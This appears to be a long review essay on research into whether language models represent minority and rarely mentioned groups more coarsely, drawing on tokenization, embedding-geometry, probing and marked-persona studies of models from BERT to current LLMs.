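If 60 percent of a group answers yes, the expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives yes a probability of exactly 0.60. With any number of possible answers, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the true distribution, so cross-entropy penalizes flattening. The intuition that training rewards flattening fits accuracy, the share of correct guesses. A model that always guesses yes is right 60 percent of the time, while one that guesses yes 60 percent of the time is right only 52 percent of the time.

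Flattening therefore needs a further cause, and there are several candidates.

Scarce data can make a model's representation of a rare group coarser, because the model fits the texts it has, and a small sample usually contains less variety than the population. For a 60/40 split, the Gini-Simpson index, a measure of variety, is 0.48, but its average in samples of n texts is 0.48 × (n − 1)/n. That average is 0.32 for three texts and 0.475 for a hundred. The shortfall therefore matters only for very rare groups or very specific contexts.

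**Limited capacity.** If a model cannot distinguish two subgroups, training on cross-entropy loss pushes it to predict their average. Suppose 90 percent of one subgroup would say yes and 30 percent of an equally large one would. The model minimizes its loss by predicting 60 percent for both. The index (the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ) is 0.18 for the first subgroup's real answers, 0.42 for the second's, and 0.48 for the model's prediction. The model therefore misses the difference between the subgroups while giving more varied answers for each than its members would.

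**Decoding.** Software that always picks the most likely word turns a 60/40 split into 100/0. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, has a milder effect. At a temperature of 0.5, a 60/40 split becomes 69/31 and an 80/20 split becomes 94/6. The gap between their indices grows from 0.16 to about 0.32, so using the same setting for every group can magnify a difference between groups. Low temperature cannot explain all of the flattening that Wang and colleagues found in comparisons with real people, because they used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

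**Post-training.** After next-word training, developers usually train a model further on ratings of its answers. If 60 percent of raters prefer one answer, a model that maximizes average approval will always give it. Developers often reduce this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Wang and colleagues limit their theoretical claims to training to predict text, but they suggest that alignment, which includes training on ratings, made the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 especially uniform.

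### Text by outsiders

Wang and colleagues' other argument avoids the problem with cross-entropy. Online text rarely comes with its author's identity, and when a text names a group, the author is at least as likely to be an outsider as a member. A model asked to speak as a member may therefore reproduce what outsiders write about the group. If outsiders describe the group uniformly, as the outgroup homogeneity effect suggests, even a model that predicts the text perfectly will portray the group as more uniform than it is.

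The argument applies to dominant groups too, since Wang and colleagues suggest that uses of the label "White" may come disproportionately from people of other races. The effect also depends on the prompt. The training text includes first-person writing by group members, and a model could represent both members' and outsiders' viewpoints and use the one the prompt suggests. A name associated with a group might then elicit a different description than the group's label.

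### Frequency or status

The arguments make different predictions about two groups that text mentions equally often but that differ in status.

| Argument | What drives the effect | Prediction at equal frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | How often a distinction occurs and how much it helps prediction | No gap if text draws equally many distinctions |
| Minority collapse | How often each word occurs | No gap |
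| Low-rank bias | How much variance a distinction accounts for | No gap if text draws equally many distinctions |
| Cross-entropy alone | Nothing | No gap |
| Outsider authorship | Who writes the text that names the group | Lower-status group more uniform if outsiders write more of that text |

A group's status can also affect how often text describes differences among its members. Writers might mention two groups equally often but describe one group's members by profession, region and opinion, and the other's only as members of the group. A model would then have few examples from which to learn the second group's subdivisions. Matching groups on how often text names them does not remove this difference, so a gap in representational detail that remains after matching could still come from the model's limited capacity.

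Comparing models of different sizes can also help tell the explanations apart. The gap between groups should shrink as models grow wider if limited capacity is the main cause, but it should persist if the cause is outsiders' writing, because a larger model will reproduce the same one-sided text more faithfully.

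## What word embeddings show about rarely mentioned groups

Between 2021 and 2023, several research groups measured how language models represent common and rare names. Their figures come mostly from BERT, a small model that Google released in 2018. They used country names and American first names, which are only indirect stand-ins for groups of people.

### How tokenization splits rare names

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into pieces. Developers build its vocabulary in advance, typically with an algorithm that starts from single characters and repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces that often occur together, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. BERT's vocabulary holds about 30,000 pieces. Common words end up whole, each with its own embedding, while rare words remain split into pieces that also appear in other words. BERT's tokenizer splits "Andorra" into "And" and "orra",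 so the model has to build its representation of the country from the embeddings of a conjunction and a meaningless ending.

Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, ran this tokenizer on the names of the 193 member states of the United Nations. It kept 134 names whole and split 25 other one-word names. The remaining 34 have several words, and "Sao Tome and Principe" takes nine pieces. The frequency of a name in BERT's training text explained 38 percent of the variation in the number of pieces, even though a very common name like "United States" counts as two. The pattern is starker for cities. Of 89 Nigerian cities with one-word names and more than 100,000 people, only Lagos is a single piece, compared with 53 of 64 such cities in the United Kingdom.

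Splitting also complicates measurement, because a researcher has to turn several hidden states into one vector. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the pieces, the split country names were more alike than the whole ones, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.668 against 0.628. When they used only the first piece, the split names were less alike, at 0.589 against 0.625. Because the direction of the difference depends on this arbitrary choice, it is not evidence that BERT represents split names more coarsely. Their main comparisons used only the 134 whole names, which left out many of the rarest.

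A name split into several pieces is not necessarily harder to recognize. In a 2021 experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained probes to identify words from a model's hidden states. The probes misidentified 4 percent of split words and 17 percent of whole words, even though they received only the first piece of each split word. That piece's hidden state already contained information from the later pieces. The error rate was higher for whole words because they included the most common words, which the probes often confused.

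### Country names in BERT

The 2021 paper first found a correlation of 0.63 between word frequency and the size of the enclosing ball across 500 random words. The researchers then studied country names, prompted by the criticism that journalists often write about Africa as if it were homogeneous. The table shows the average ball radius for each region's country names as a percentage of the North American average. The second column uses the same set of sentences for every name, such as one about wanting to visit the country and try its food.

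| Region | Sentences from Wikipedia | Identical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 100 | 100 |
| Europe | 92 | 89 |
| Middle East | 92 | 92 |
| Asia | 91 | 89 |
| South America | 89 | 88 |
| Oceania | 87 | 88 |
| Central America and the Caribbean | 85 | 87 |
| Africa | 85 | 87 |

African country names have about 85 percent of the North American radius. But "North America" here is little more than the United States, Canada and Mexico, because Central America and the Caribbean are counted separately, and most of the gap is between those few names and the rest. With identical sentences, the averages for Europe and Africa differ by only two points. A version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages gave similar results, with Africa at 83 percent and Europe at 89.

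The 2022 paper compared countries with one another instead of comparing mentions of the same country. Zhou and colleagues sorted the 134 whole names by frequency and computed the average cosine similarity within each tenth. The average was 0.610 for the rarest tenth and 0.582 for the most frequent. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Haiti had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with 59 other countries, and France with 21.

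Counts like these exaggerate small differences, because a slight shift in the average can move many pairs across the threshold. They are also unstable. The 2021 paper found only 12 such neighbours for France, although it compared each country with more names. Across all 134 countries, frequency explained only 8 percent of the variation in a country's average similarity to the others, and 9 percent when the names appeared in identical sentences.

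The two measures are also not fully independent. If the embeddings for individual mentions of "France" scatter widely, each will on average point further away from any other country's name, even if their centre is no further from the centres for other countries. Wider scatter could therefore explain some or all of the apparent distinctiveness of frequently named countries.

This helps reconcile the country results with the finding that rare words are easier to identify. Suppose the clouds of two rare names have centres 1 unit apart and a standard deviation of 0.1 along the line between them, while two common names have centres 2 units apart and a standard deviation of 1. The common names are twice as far apart, but the best possible probe is right 84 percent of the time for them and virtually always for the rare names. Rare names can be close together and still easy to tell apart, so a high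 cosine similarity does not show that BERT confuses them.

In a further experiment in the 2021 paper, Zhou and colleagues placed each of 500 words in the same 30 sentences and trained a classifier to identify the sentence from the word's hidden state alone. The error rate was 4.5 percent for words that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in BERT's training text and below 0.07 percent for those that occurred more than 100,000 times. These results suggest that BERT mixes more of the surrounding sentence into the hidden state of a common word, so the cloud for "France" may be larger because it contains more information about the sentences, not because BERT has learned more about France.

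This could still matter, because a model may distinguish less sharply between two people described in different ways if context changes a name's hidden state less. However, even the rarest words in this test retained enough context for the classifier to be right more than 95 percent of the time.

The 2022 paper also tested how well BERT could fill in a country's name when it was hidden, using 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of the 134 countries. BERT was right 42 percent of the time for the quarter of countries with the largest economies and 26 percent for the quarter with the smallest. Its guesses for the poorest country in the world were China, India and Brazil. But a model trained on cross-entropy should favour names that occur often when the sentence leaves the answer open, so the gap in accuracy could arise even if BERT represented every country in equal detail.

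### First names and racial groups

Research on American first names bears more directly on ethnic groups. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, collected 3,757 names and labelled each with the gender and racial group most common among its bearers. They then estimated how often each name occurs in the training text of the language models BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet.

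White men's names were the most common in every collection of text, but the differences by race and gender were not simply additive. In the web text behind T5, the median name occurred about 163,000 times for White men, 126,000 for Black men, 42,000 for White women and 17,000 for Black women. BERT's tokenizer kept 62 percent of White men's names whole, compared with 56 percent of Black men's, 31 percent of White women's and 8 percent of Black women's.

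Wolfe and Caliskan measured how much a name's hidden state changes with context. They took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing the name "Taylor", replaced "Taylor" with each of the other names they studied, and computed the average cosine similarity between each name's hidden states across the sentences. Rarer names had more similar hidden states, with rank correlations between frequency and similarity ranging from −0.52 to −0.76 depending on the model and layer. Every name appeared in the same test sentences, so differences between those sentences cannot explain the result.

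The measure has weaknesses, though. In GPT-2's last layer, the average similarity was 0.81 for whole names and 0.97 for split ones, but Ethayarajh had found that even unrelated words score close to 1 there. Splitting a name may also raise its score by itself, because the later pieces always follow the same earlier pieces, so part of their context never changes. Wolfe and Caliskan acknowledge that rare words unrelated to any social group might show the same pattern, but they did not test any, so the study cannot show that the pattern is specific to social groups.

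The original paper explained the cosine results by proposing that the models had overfitted rare names, tying them too closely to the few contexts in which they occurred in training. It cited as evidence that rare names changed more between the embedding and the later layers. Wolfe (2022) withdrew that evidence in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, because a bug had fed the data into the calculation the wrong way round and the corrected code showed no significant relationship. The correction does not affect the cosine results, but it leaves them without an established explanation.

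The same paper tested whether rare names have more negative or stereotyped associations, which is a question about content instead of spread. In BERT, rarer minority names were closer to unpleasant words (the correlation between frequency and pleasantness was 0.49). But the correlation was −0.02 with a shorter list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and it was no higher than 0.23 in any other model. For gender, the direction was reversed, and BERT associated women's names more closely with family instead of career the more common they were (the correlation between frequency and association with career was −0.55). Names that are mentioned more often can therefore have more stereotyped associations, as one would expect if the text itself is stereotyped.

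Since race, frequency and splitting are correlated, any one of them could account for differences between groups of names. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) tried to separate the effect of race from that of splitting. They chose 686 names, with up to 30 for each combination of race, gender and number of pieces, and inserted them into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. They put particular words in the wrong answers and recorded how often the model chose an answer containing each word, which gave every name 736 error rates, one for each word. For the name Nichelle, for example, the model chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent".

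An and Rudinger then assigned each profile to whichever of two groups had the closer average. With BERT, this separated the names of Black and White women perfectly, even when all the names were single pieces. It also usually separated names of the same race and gender that had different numbers of pieces. Race and the number of pieces therefore both affected behaviour, though less strongly in GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. The researchers did not match the names on frequency, so frequency may still contribute to the racial difference. The test also shows that BERT treats two groups differently, but there could still be equal variety within each.

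### Neighbouring results from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the country-name measurements on current embedding models or on decoder models, the kind that generates text in chatbots. Several studies from 2026 are similar, but each uses different groups, a different measure or both.

The closest geometric result is about languages. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) passed sentences in 30 languages through nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. In the last layer of every model, representations of pieces of text had higher cosine similarity in languages with less available text. The rank correlation between similarity and amount of text ranged from −0.95 in Llama 3.1 8B to −0.25 in Gemma 3 12B. A second measure, which ignores offsets and shows how evenly variance is spread over the available dimensions, followed the same pattern in the last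 layer, but its differences were small and its direction varied in earlier layers. The link between scarce text and closely packed representations thus also appears in modern models, at least for whole languages. It was weakest in Gemma, the family with the strongest multilingual abilities.

*Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) examined how 12 tokenizers associated with large language models handle first names. Among 7,469 fairly common names, 47.2 percent of those typical of White Americans stayed whole in at least one tokenizer, compared with 46.4 percent of those typical of Asian Americans and 17.6 percent of those typical of Black Americans. After adjustment for length and frequency, measured as the number of Florida voters with the name, the odds for Black names were still 0.42 times those for White names. Novels, news and history books may mention some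 names far more often than voter counts would suggest, so the remaining gap could still come from frequency in text.

Nayeem and Rafiei also tested whether splitting affects hidden states in three current models. They matched 200 whole names with split names of the same race, gender and approximate frequency, and gave both names in each pair the same description, for example of a job applicant. At an intermediate layer, they computed how strongly the hidden state favoured adjectives such as "excellent" over ones such as "lacking". Averaged over the models, whole names scored slightly higher on competence for a job. The gap was large in Qwen and tiny in Llama, and in Ministral it was negative on one other task. By the end of the network, the average gap for hiring had reversed. An internal difference between names can therefore disappear or reverse before it reaches the output.

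The effect of splitting on behaviour also seems to depend on the task. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had five small open models choose which of two names better fitted a sentence. The models tended to prefer popular names, but the number of pieces a name was split into made little difference.

The newer evidence on countries is mixed. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman et al., 2026) measured the distances between the hidden states for different countries in three current models and found that they correlated with differences in how people in 43 countries answered the World Values Survey, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.52. Countries that are close together in a model may therefore really be similar, which the BERT studies did not check. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) reports that large language models infer nationality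 from names better than older models do, but are still less accurate for rare nationalities.

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) maps countries by the output that models produce for them across many tasks. African countries cluster on the map, but the wealthy countries of Western Europe form one of its densest groups, so similar output may not be limited to poor or rarely mentioned countries. This is only suggestive, because the map compresses the data into two dimensions and such projections do not reliably preserve density.

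### Frequency, wealth and status

The BERT studies support a limited form of the representation claim, that how often text mentions a name is related to the geometry of its hidden states. Because the studies used identical test sentences, differences between those sentences cannot explain the relationship. But frequent names may also occur in more varied training text, and that variety could explain it. Ruling this out would require training models on texts that differ only in how often a name occurs.

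It is harder to establish whether a group's status matters beyond how often it is mentioned, because the two rise together. In Zhou and colleagues' 2022 data, the correlation between how often BERT's training text names a country and the size of its economy is 0.82. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.81 between mentions and economy size in two large collections of English image captions. The correlations with population and with income per person were only about 0.3. The total size of a country's economy, however, is a poor stand-in for its status.

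In BERT, frequency and economic output predict a country's average similarity to other countries almost equally well, with correlations of about −0.29 and −0.28. If the two factors are also correlated at 0.82 among the 134 countries in that analysis, holding either constant leaves the other with a correlation of only about −0.1. That is too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size, so the data cannot show which factor matters.

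A better test would compare countries that appear equally often in text. Qatar appears about 22,800 times in BERT's training text and Madagascar about 23,500 times, although Qatar's economy was 13 times as large. If many such pairs still differed in the spread or separation of their hidden states, frequency could not be the reason. First names allow a similar comparison, since many Black men's names appear in text more often than many White women's. But even a clear difference would apply only to the names, because none of the geometric studies of BERT had the model describe the people with those names or in those countries.

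## What probes find inside current language models

The studies of names show how widely hidden states scatter, but not whether a model uses the information in them. Research on newer models tests this more directly by reading information from the hidden states with a probe or similar tool, then checking whether the same information appears in the model's answers. If the hidden states distinguish a minority culture but the answers do not, coarse representation is not the cause.

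### Recognizing names and recalling them

Chelombitko and colleagues, who required their probes to outperform a spelling classifier, ran the broadest test of this kind. They took 27 roles from a standard catalogue of folklore motifs, such as the sun god and the supreme sky god, and recorded which figure fills each role in ten mythologies. These range from mythologies that are prominent in English text, such as the Greek and Roman, to ones that are not, such as the Finnish and Ukrainian. They then applied four instruments to 18 open models with between 1 and 34 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

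The researchers first used a probe. They gave each model a sentence stating that a named figure embodies a certain role, without mentioning the figure's culture. They then averaged the hidden states over the name and trained the probe to pick the right culture out of ten.

The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies a model's final readout to hidden states from earlier layers. This shows which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer, so they could see how early the right name appeared.

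For activation patching, the researchers copied the hidden state from a question about one culture into a question about another, and checked whether this made the model more likely to give the first culture's name than the second's. Finally, they asked each model for the names directly, phrasing every question five ways, and counted a question as correct if the model answered most of the phrasings correctly.

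The probes identified the culture for 79 percent of names on average, compared with 60 percent for the spelling classifier, but the models produced the right name only 26 percent of the time. Part of this gap comes from the format, since the probes chose among ten options and the models had to produce a name. When the models were given multiple-choice questions with ten figures who fill the same role, one from each mythology, their accuracy rose to 67 percent.

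| Model | Probe | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Mean of all 18 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

In every model, the most common outcome was a correct probe and a wrong free answer, which occurred in 51 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the model. Both failed in 10 to 33 percent. Under the logit lens, the right name rarely became the top candidate before the last 12 percent of layers, though Greek and Roman names emerged slightly earlier than the rest, by about 1.3 layers in a 32-layer model. Patching had its largest effect in the last quarter of the network. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultures distinctly but lose the distinction at the readout.

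### Is the readout to blame?

The free question required the model to produce the name, while the probe was given it. Language models process text from left to right, and the name came before the role in the probe's sentence, so the hidden states over the name contained nothing about the role. The probe therefore tests only whether a model recognizes, for example, that Ukko is Finnish, which a person can do without being able to name the Finnish sky god.

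So the probe's success does not show that the hidden states contained the name "Ukko" while the model was producing its answer. To show that, a researcher would have to find the name in the hidden states computed for the question itself. The logit lens examines those hidden states, but it uses the model's own readout, so it cannot reveal a name that the readout misses.

The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. Gemma 4 31B chose the right name 95 percent of the time when given the ten names, but produced it only 43 percent of the time without them. Five of the 18 models also scored higher on multiple choice than their probes did, so a probe's accuracy is not an upper limit on the information a model contains.

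The probe's success on a name also barely predicts whether the model will answer correctly, so the large share of cases with a correct probe and a wrong answer is less informative than it seems. That share averaged 65 percent, and both failed in another 18 percent. When the answer was wrong, the probe was therefore right about 78 percent of the time (0.65 divided by 0.83), almost the same as its overall accuracy of 79 percent. (These shares imply that 17 percent of answers were right instead of 26, so the scoring probably differed.) The comparison between models is similar. The four Gemma 4 models had the lowest probe accuracies of the 18, but two of them gave the most correct answers.

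This is evidence that coarse representation isn't the cause of the wrong answers, because if it were, the answers should be worse where the probe fails. But it also means the probe is a poor measure of the knowledge a model uses when it answers.

Patching gives stronger evidence than a probe because it changes what the model does. However, its effect would probably peak in the late layers no matter where the failure occurred. Near the last layer, the hidden state already contains an almost finished answer, so copying that state into another question copies the answer too.

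The best evidence that the models store more than they produce comes from asking the same question in different languages. Chelombitko and colleagues asked every question both in English and in a present-day language linked to the culture, such as Finnish or Modern Greek. Success on one phrasing correlated at 0.57 with success on another phrasing in the same language, but at only 0.29 with success in the other language. Accuracy for Greek figures was 24 percentage points higher in English, while accuracy for Finnish and Chinese figures was 6 to 7 points higher in their own languages. A model that answers correctly in Finnish but not in English must have stored the name and failed to retrieve it when asked in English. That failure could happen in the middle layers, where the model looks up the name, rather than in the readout.

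The wrong answers don't look much like flattening either. The paper describes rare names as collapsing onto those of dominant traditions, but when a model failed on all five phrasings, its wrong answers began with the same word only 1.1 percent of the time. They tended to be refusals, hedges or other figures from the right mythology. The clearest collapse appeared in multiple choice, where models chose the Greek counterpart in 49 percent of their errors about Roman figures, compared with about 11 percent expected by chance. But Roman mythology is not obscure, and the Romans themselves identified many of their gods with Greek ones. Accuracy was about as low for Roman figures (60 percent) as for Finnish ones (58 percent), and it was 78 percent for Japanese figures. Having a similar but more famous counterpart may reduce accuracy as much as rarity does.

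The larger limitation is that the study measures separation between cultures but not variety within them. If a model gave every Finnish figure the same hidden state, the probe could still identify all of them as Finnish. The study also covers mythical figures instead of living people, and it excludes sub-Saharan African, Native American and Polynesian traditions, among others. Some of the models normally reason step by step before answering, which might have helped them recall a name, but the researchers turned this off.

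### Overlap between cultures

Other research suggests that models' internal representations mix cultures together. *Entangled in Representations* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduced CultureScope, a method for listing what a model associates with a country. The model answers a question, such as where people in Greece like to go on holiday. The researchers then combine the hidden states of the nouns and verbs in the answer and insert the result into a second prompt that asks for cultural knowledge. The model lists items in response, and the researchers discard those that have little to do with the question.

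From these lists they compute a flattening score. Let K_s be the set of items listed for country s, U the items listed for every country, and σ_t(k) the weight of item k among all the items listed for country t, where the weights add up to 1. Then

$$F(t \to s) = \sum_{k \notin U} \sigma_t(k)\,\mathbf{1}[k \in K_s]$$

The last factor is 1 if the item also appears in the list for country s and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the share of country t's list that also appears in country s's list, leaving out what all countries have in common.

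In Llama 3.1 8B, one of three models tested, the model's lists for countries in the same region tended to overlap in both directions. Its lists for the United States, Iran and China also covered much of what it listed for other countries. Yu and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to represent less documented cultures, such as those of Ethiopia and Algeria, through better documented ones.

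The score has a weakness that could produce this pattern by itself. Suppose a model's lists were random selections from the same 1,000 items. A country with 300 items would cover about 30 percent of any other country's list, and a country with 100 items would cover about 10 percent. Countries that the model knows more about would then look like sources of flattening even if the model did not confuse them with other countries. The score also does not distinguish mistakes from customs that neighbouring countries really share.

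CultureScope also leaves open whether the readout is at fault. The model has to write the list, so the list would omit any item that is present in the hidden states but hard to express.

Yu and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice questions in which the wrong options were correct answers for other countries. On questions about countries whose main language has little text available, Llama chose the right answer 39 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent overall. It chose the option from a country with a well-documented language 21 percent of the time, and each of the other wrong options 19 percent of the time. This small difference suggests that the model mostly lacked the knowledge, rather than replacing it with knowledge about a dominant country. Yu and colleagues similarly conclude that models show less cultural bias toward poorly documented cultures because they know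 little about them.

Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed view of what cultures share. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tested whether Gemma 2 9B distinguishes countries. They collected about 4,300 statements about the customs of 22 countries, removed the country names, and trained probes to identify the country. The best probe's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 53 percent, compared with about 4.5 percent for guessing. A perfect score was impossible because many statements, such as that tea is popular, are true of several countries, and because the labels included England and Scotland as well as the United Kingdom.

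The researchers then looked for autoencoder features whose activity revealed the most about the country. Many were regional. China, Japan, South Korea and Thailand shared features for Asian ethnicity and for places in China, while Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey shared one for olives and olive oil. Others were specific to one country, such as those for Indian food and institutions or the Japanese government. Features in early layers mostly responded to particular words, like "Indian", while those in later layers mostly responded to broader topics.

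The features for Chinese places may be a case of entanglement, since the model apparently also uses them to represent Thailand and Japan. But shared features do not by themselves make a representation coarse, because a model can combine them with more specific ones. Whether the model represents Thailand in less detail than China depends on how many further distinctions it makes, and Khanuja and colleagues did not count these distinctions.

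One of the features specific to Russia concerns sanctions and geopolitics. Foreign news about Russia often covers these subjects, but they would hardly help a model tell one Russian from another. This fits the argument that models learn about groups from text by outsiders, although a single example is weak evidence.

The choice of countries limits what the study can show about rare groups. Khanuja and colleagues included only countries with at least 500 statements in their source, which excluded all of sub-Saharan Africa. GPT-4.1 wrote about half of the statements they used, and an automated system wrote the feature descriptions. They acknowledge that treating each country as one culture overlooks the variety within it.

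They used the same features to see which country a model defaults to when a prompt does not specify one. The features active in Gemma's responses were closest to the average pattern for the United States in 33 percent of cases and for the United Kingdom in 27 percent. When the prompt named a country, the responses were spread much more evenly across countries. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that most of the models it examined did much better when the prompt stated the cultural context. A generic answer may therefore mean that a model defaulted to a dominant culture rather than that it lacks detail about the others.

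### Comparing internal distances with survey answers

A model could separate groups perfectly and still misrepresent how they differ. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) tested this by comparing the distances between groups inside Mistral 7B with Americans' answers to 1,494 Pew Research Center survey questions. The study used 169 groups of respondents, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29.

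Robbani measured how far apart the answers were for every two groups defined by the same pair of attributes, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the share of answers that would have to change for the two groups to match, multiplied by how far those answers would have to move along the scale. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another agree on an agree-or-disagree question, the distance is 0.2. Robbani averaged the distance over up to 300 questions.

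Robbani then gave the model short descriptions of the same groups and computed the cosine distances between its internal representations of them. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances measures how closely the model's arrangement of the groups matches the survey's. It would be 1 if both gave the same order for all pairs of groups, from most alike to least alike.

Robbani looked for this arrangement at 1,089 places in the network, most of them attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier positions in the text. With so many places to choose from, the best one will score well partly by chance, so Robbani selected it using one part of the data and scored it on another. The table shows the results from two ways of dividing the data.

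| Attributes that define the groups | Rank correlation with survey distances |
|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59 to 0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.58 to 0.63 |
| Religion and party | 0.50 to 0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30 to 0.41 |
| Race and religion | 0.21 to 0.32 |

The arrangement matched the survey data least closely for groups defined by race and religion, and the match varied with the wording of the description. At the best head, the correlation was 0.45 with one wording and 0.16 with another. Distances from one half of the survey data almost perfectly matched those from the other half, so noise in the survey does not explain the poor match. Similarity between the words themselves explains part of the correlation. One head did well for all six pairs of attributes, but its result for race and religion was no longer statistically significant after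 Robbani controlled for word similarity. Race and religion was also the weakest combination in Qwen3 8B, where the correlation was not reliably better than chance.

These results are the best evidence so far that current models internally represent racial and religious groups less well than age groups or political parties. They do not show that models represent minorities less well than majorities, because the score for race and religion covers White Mormons as well as Asian Hindus, and Robbani does not report separate scores for majority and minority groups.

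The method also cannot detect flattening. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the distances, so the score would stay the same if the model placed all the groups ten times closer together. And because each description of a group yields a single point, the data contain no within-group spread.

Robbani also tested whether the model uses its internal arrangement when it answers survey questions. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt, such as changing a young Democrat into an older Republican, brought the model's predictions closer to the new group's real answers by an average of only about 0.004, compared with a total error of about 0.37. The model gave nearly the same answers for everyone, although its hidden states distinguished the groups. Robbani read the answers from the probabilities of the option letters, so the model might distinguish the groups more when it writes freely.

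Robbani got similar results from activation patching, which copied the output of all 32 attention heads in one layer from one group's prompt into another's. Only the effect for race and ideology remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the internal arrangement for that pair was among the least faithful. For age and party, where the arrangement was among the most faithful, the evidence for an effect was only suggestive. Six pairs of attributes were too few to establish how faithfulness relates to use in general, but the results show that a faithful arrangement does not guarantee that the model relies on it.

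A probe can extract some of the unused information. Using one attention head, Robbani predicted each group's answers 21 to 31 percent more accurately than the model did. However, a method that ignored the group and averaged the other groups' real answers to the same question was more accurate than the probes. For groups defined by age and party, its error was 0.133, compared with 0.211 for the best probe and 0.300 for the model. The probes were also almost useless for predicting which groups would agree most with a particular statement. The arrangement is accurate when averaged over hundreds of questions, but too imprecise to show how groups differ on any single question.

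Robbani argues that models give uniform answers for at least two reasons. For some attributes the model has a good internal arrangement but barely uses it, while for others, such as race combined with religion, it lacks a good arrangement. If so, the readout is not the only problem, and repairing it would help only with the attributes that the model already represents well.

### The missing measurement

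All these studies measure differences between groups. The claim that models represent minority groups in less detail also concerns variety within groups, and no published study appears to have compared how much a current language model's hidden states vary within minority and majority social groups.

*Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, is the closest work on this question. The researchers gave models the demographic profiles of respondents to the World Values Survey and plotted the hidden states for 500 respondents at each layer. The points were tightly clustered in the lower layers, spread out in the middle layers, and drew together again in the upper layers. The researchers call this contraction "diversity collapse" and consider it a cause of uniform answers.

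The contraction may have a simpler explanation. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the model answered for each of the 500 simulated respondents with a number from the same short scale. The upper layers prepare the next word, so the hidden states could converge there even if the model had kept every detail about the respondents up to that point. The plots also pool all the respondents, so they do not show whether the hidden states of minorities contract more than those of majorities.

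In *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies*, Sainath (2026) studied 15 groups defined by race, gender or both. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a single direction in the hidden states predicted how strongly the model favoured each group, and marginalized groups ranked highest. That direction was closely aligned with the one that encodes gender, but not with the one that encodes race. The ranking does not measure how finely a model distinguishes the members of each group.

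A researcher could easily make the missing comparison with existing tools. They could write several hundred personal profiles that vary in age, occupation, family and opinions, then insert each group's name into every profile so that the profiles are equally varied for every group. If the covariance of the hidden states had a smaller trace for Hmong profiles than for White profiles at the same layer, the group's name would be reducing the detail with which the model represents individuals. The researcher could then train a probe to identify occupations or opinions and use it to check whether the lost variation had contained useful information.

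Such a test would cover only traits that occur in every group. Subdivisions specific to one group, such as its clans or dialects, would need a separate test.

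## Experiments on the text that models write

Several studies have compared how much generated text varies within majority and minority groups, but no study seems to have made the same comparison for hidden states. Other studies examine which words and themes distinguish text about a group. Researchers often treat both kinds of result as evidence of flattening, although descriptions of a group can be stereotyped without being uniform.

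### Marked words and caricature

Linguists call a social category marked if people usually mention it, and unmarked if they usually leave it unstated as the default. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) used this idea to study how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe imaginary people. One prompt was "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered 15 combinations of five racial or ethnic groups and three genders. Each model wrote 90 descriptions for each combination, which gave 2,700 descriptions across the two models.

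They then looked for marked words, which occur significantly more often in descriptions of one group than of the default group. White people and men served as the defaults, and a word counted as marked for Black women only if it distinguished them from both. In GPT-4's texts, the marked words for Black people included "strength", "resilience" and "community". Those for Middle Eastern people included "religious" and "hijab", and those for nonbinary people included "identity" and "norms". Most of the words that stood out for White people, such as "blonde" and "freckles", described colouring.

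None of the top words were negative. Compared with people answering the same kind of prompt, the models used more words from published lists of racial stereotypes, but only flattering ones such as "tall" and "athletic". GPT-3.5 used words from the list of Black stereotypes more often for White people than for Black people. A fixed list can therefore miss much of the stereotyping in a text, so Cheng and colleagues preferred to identify marked words from the texts themselves.

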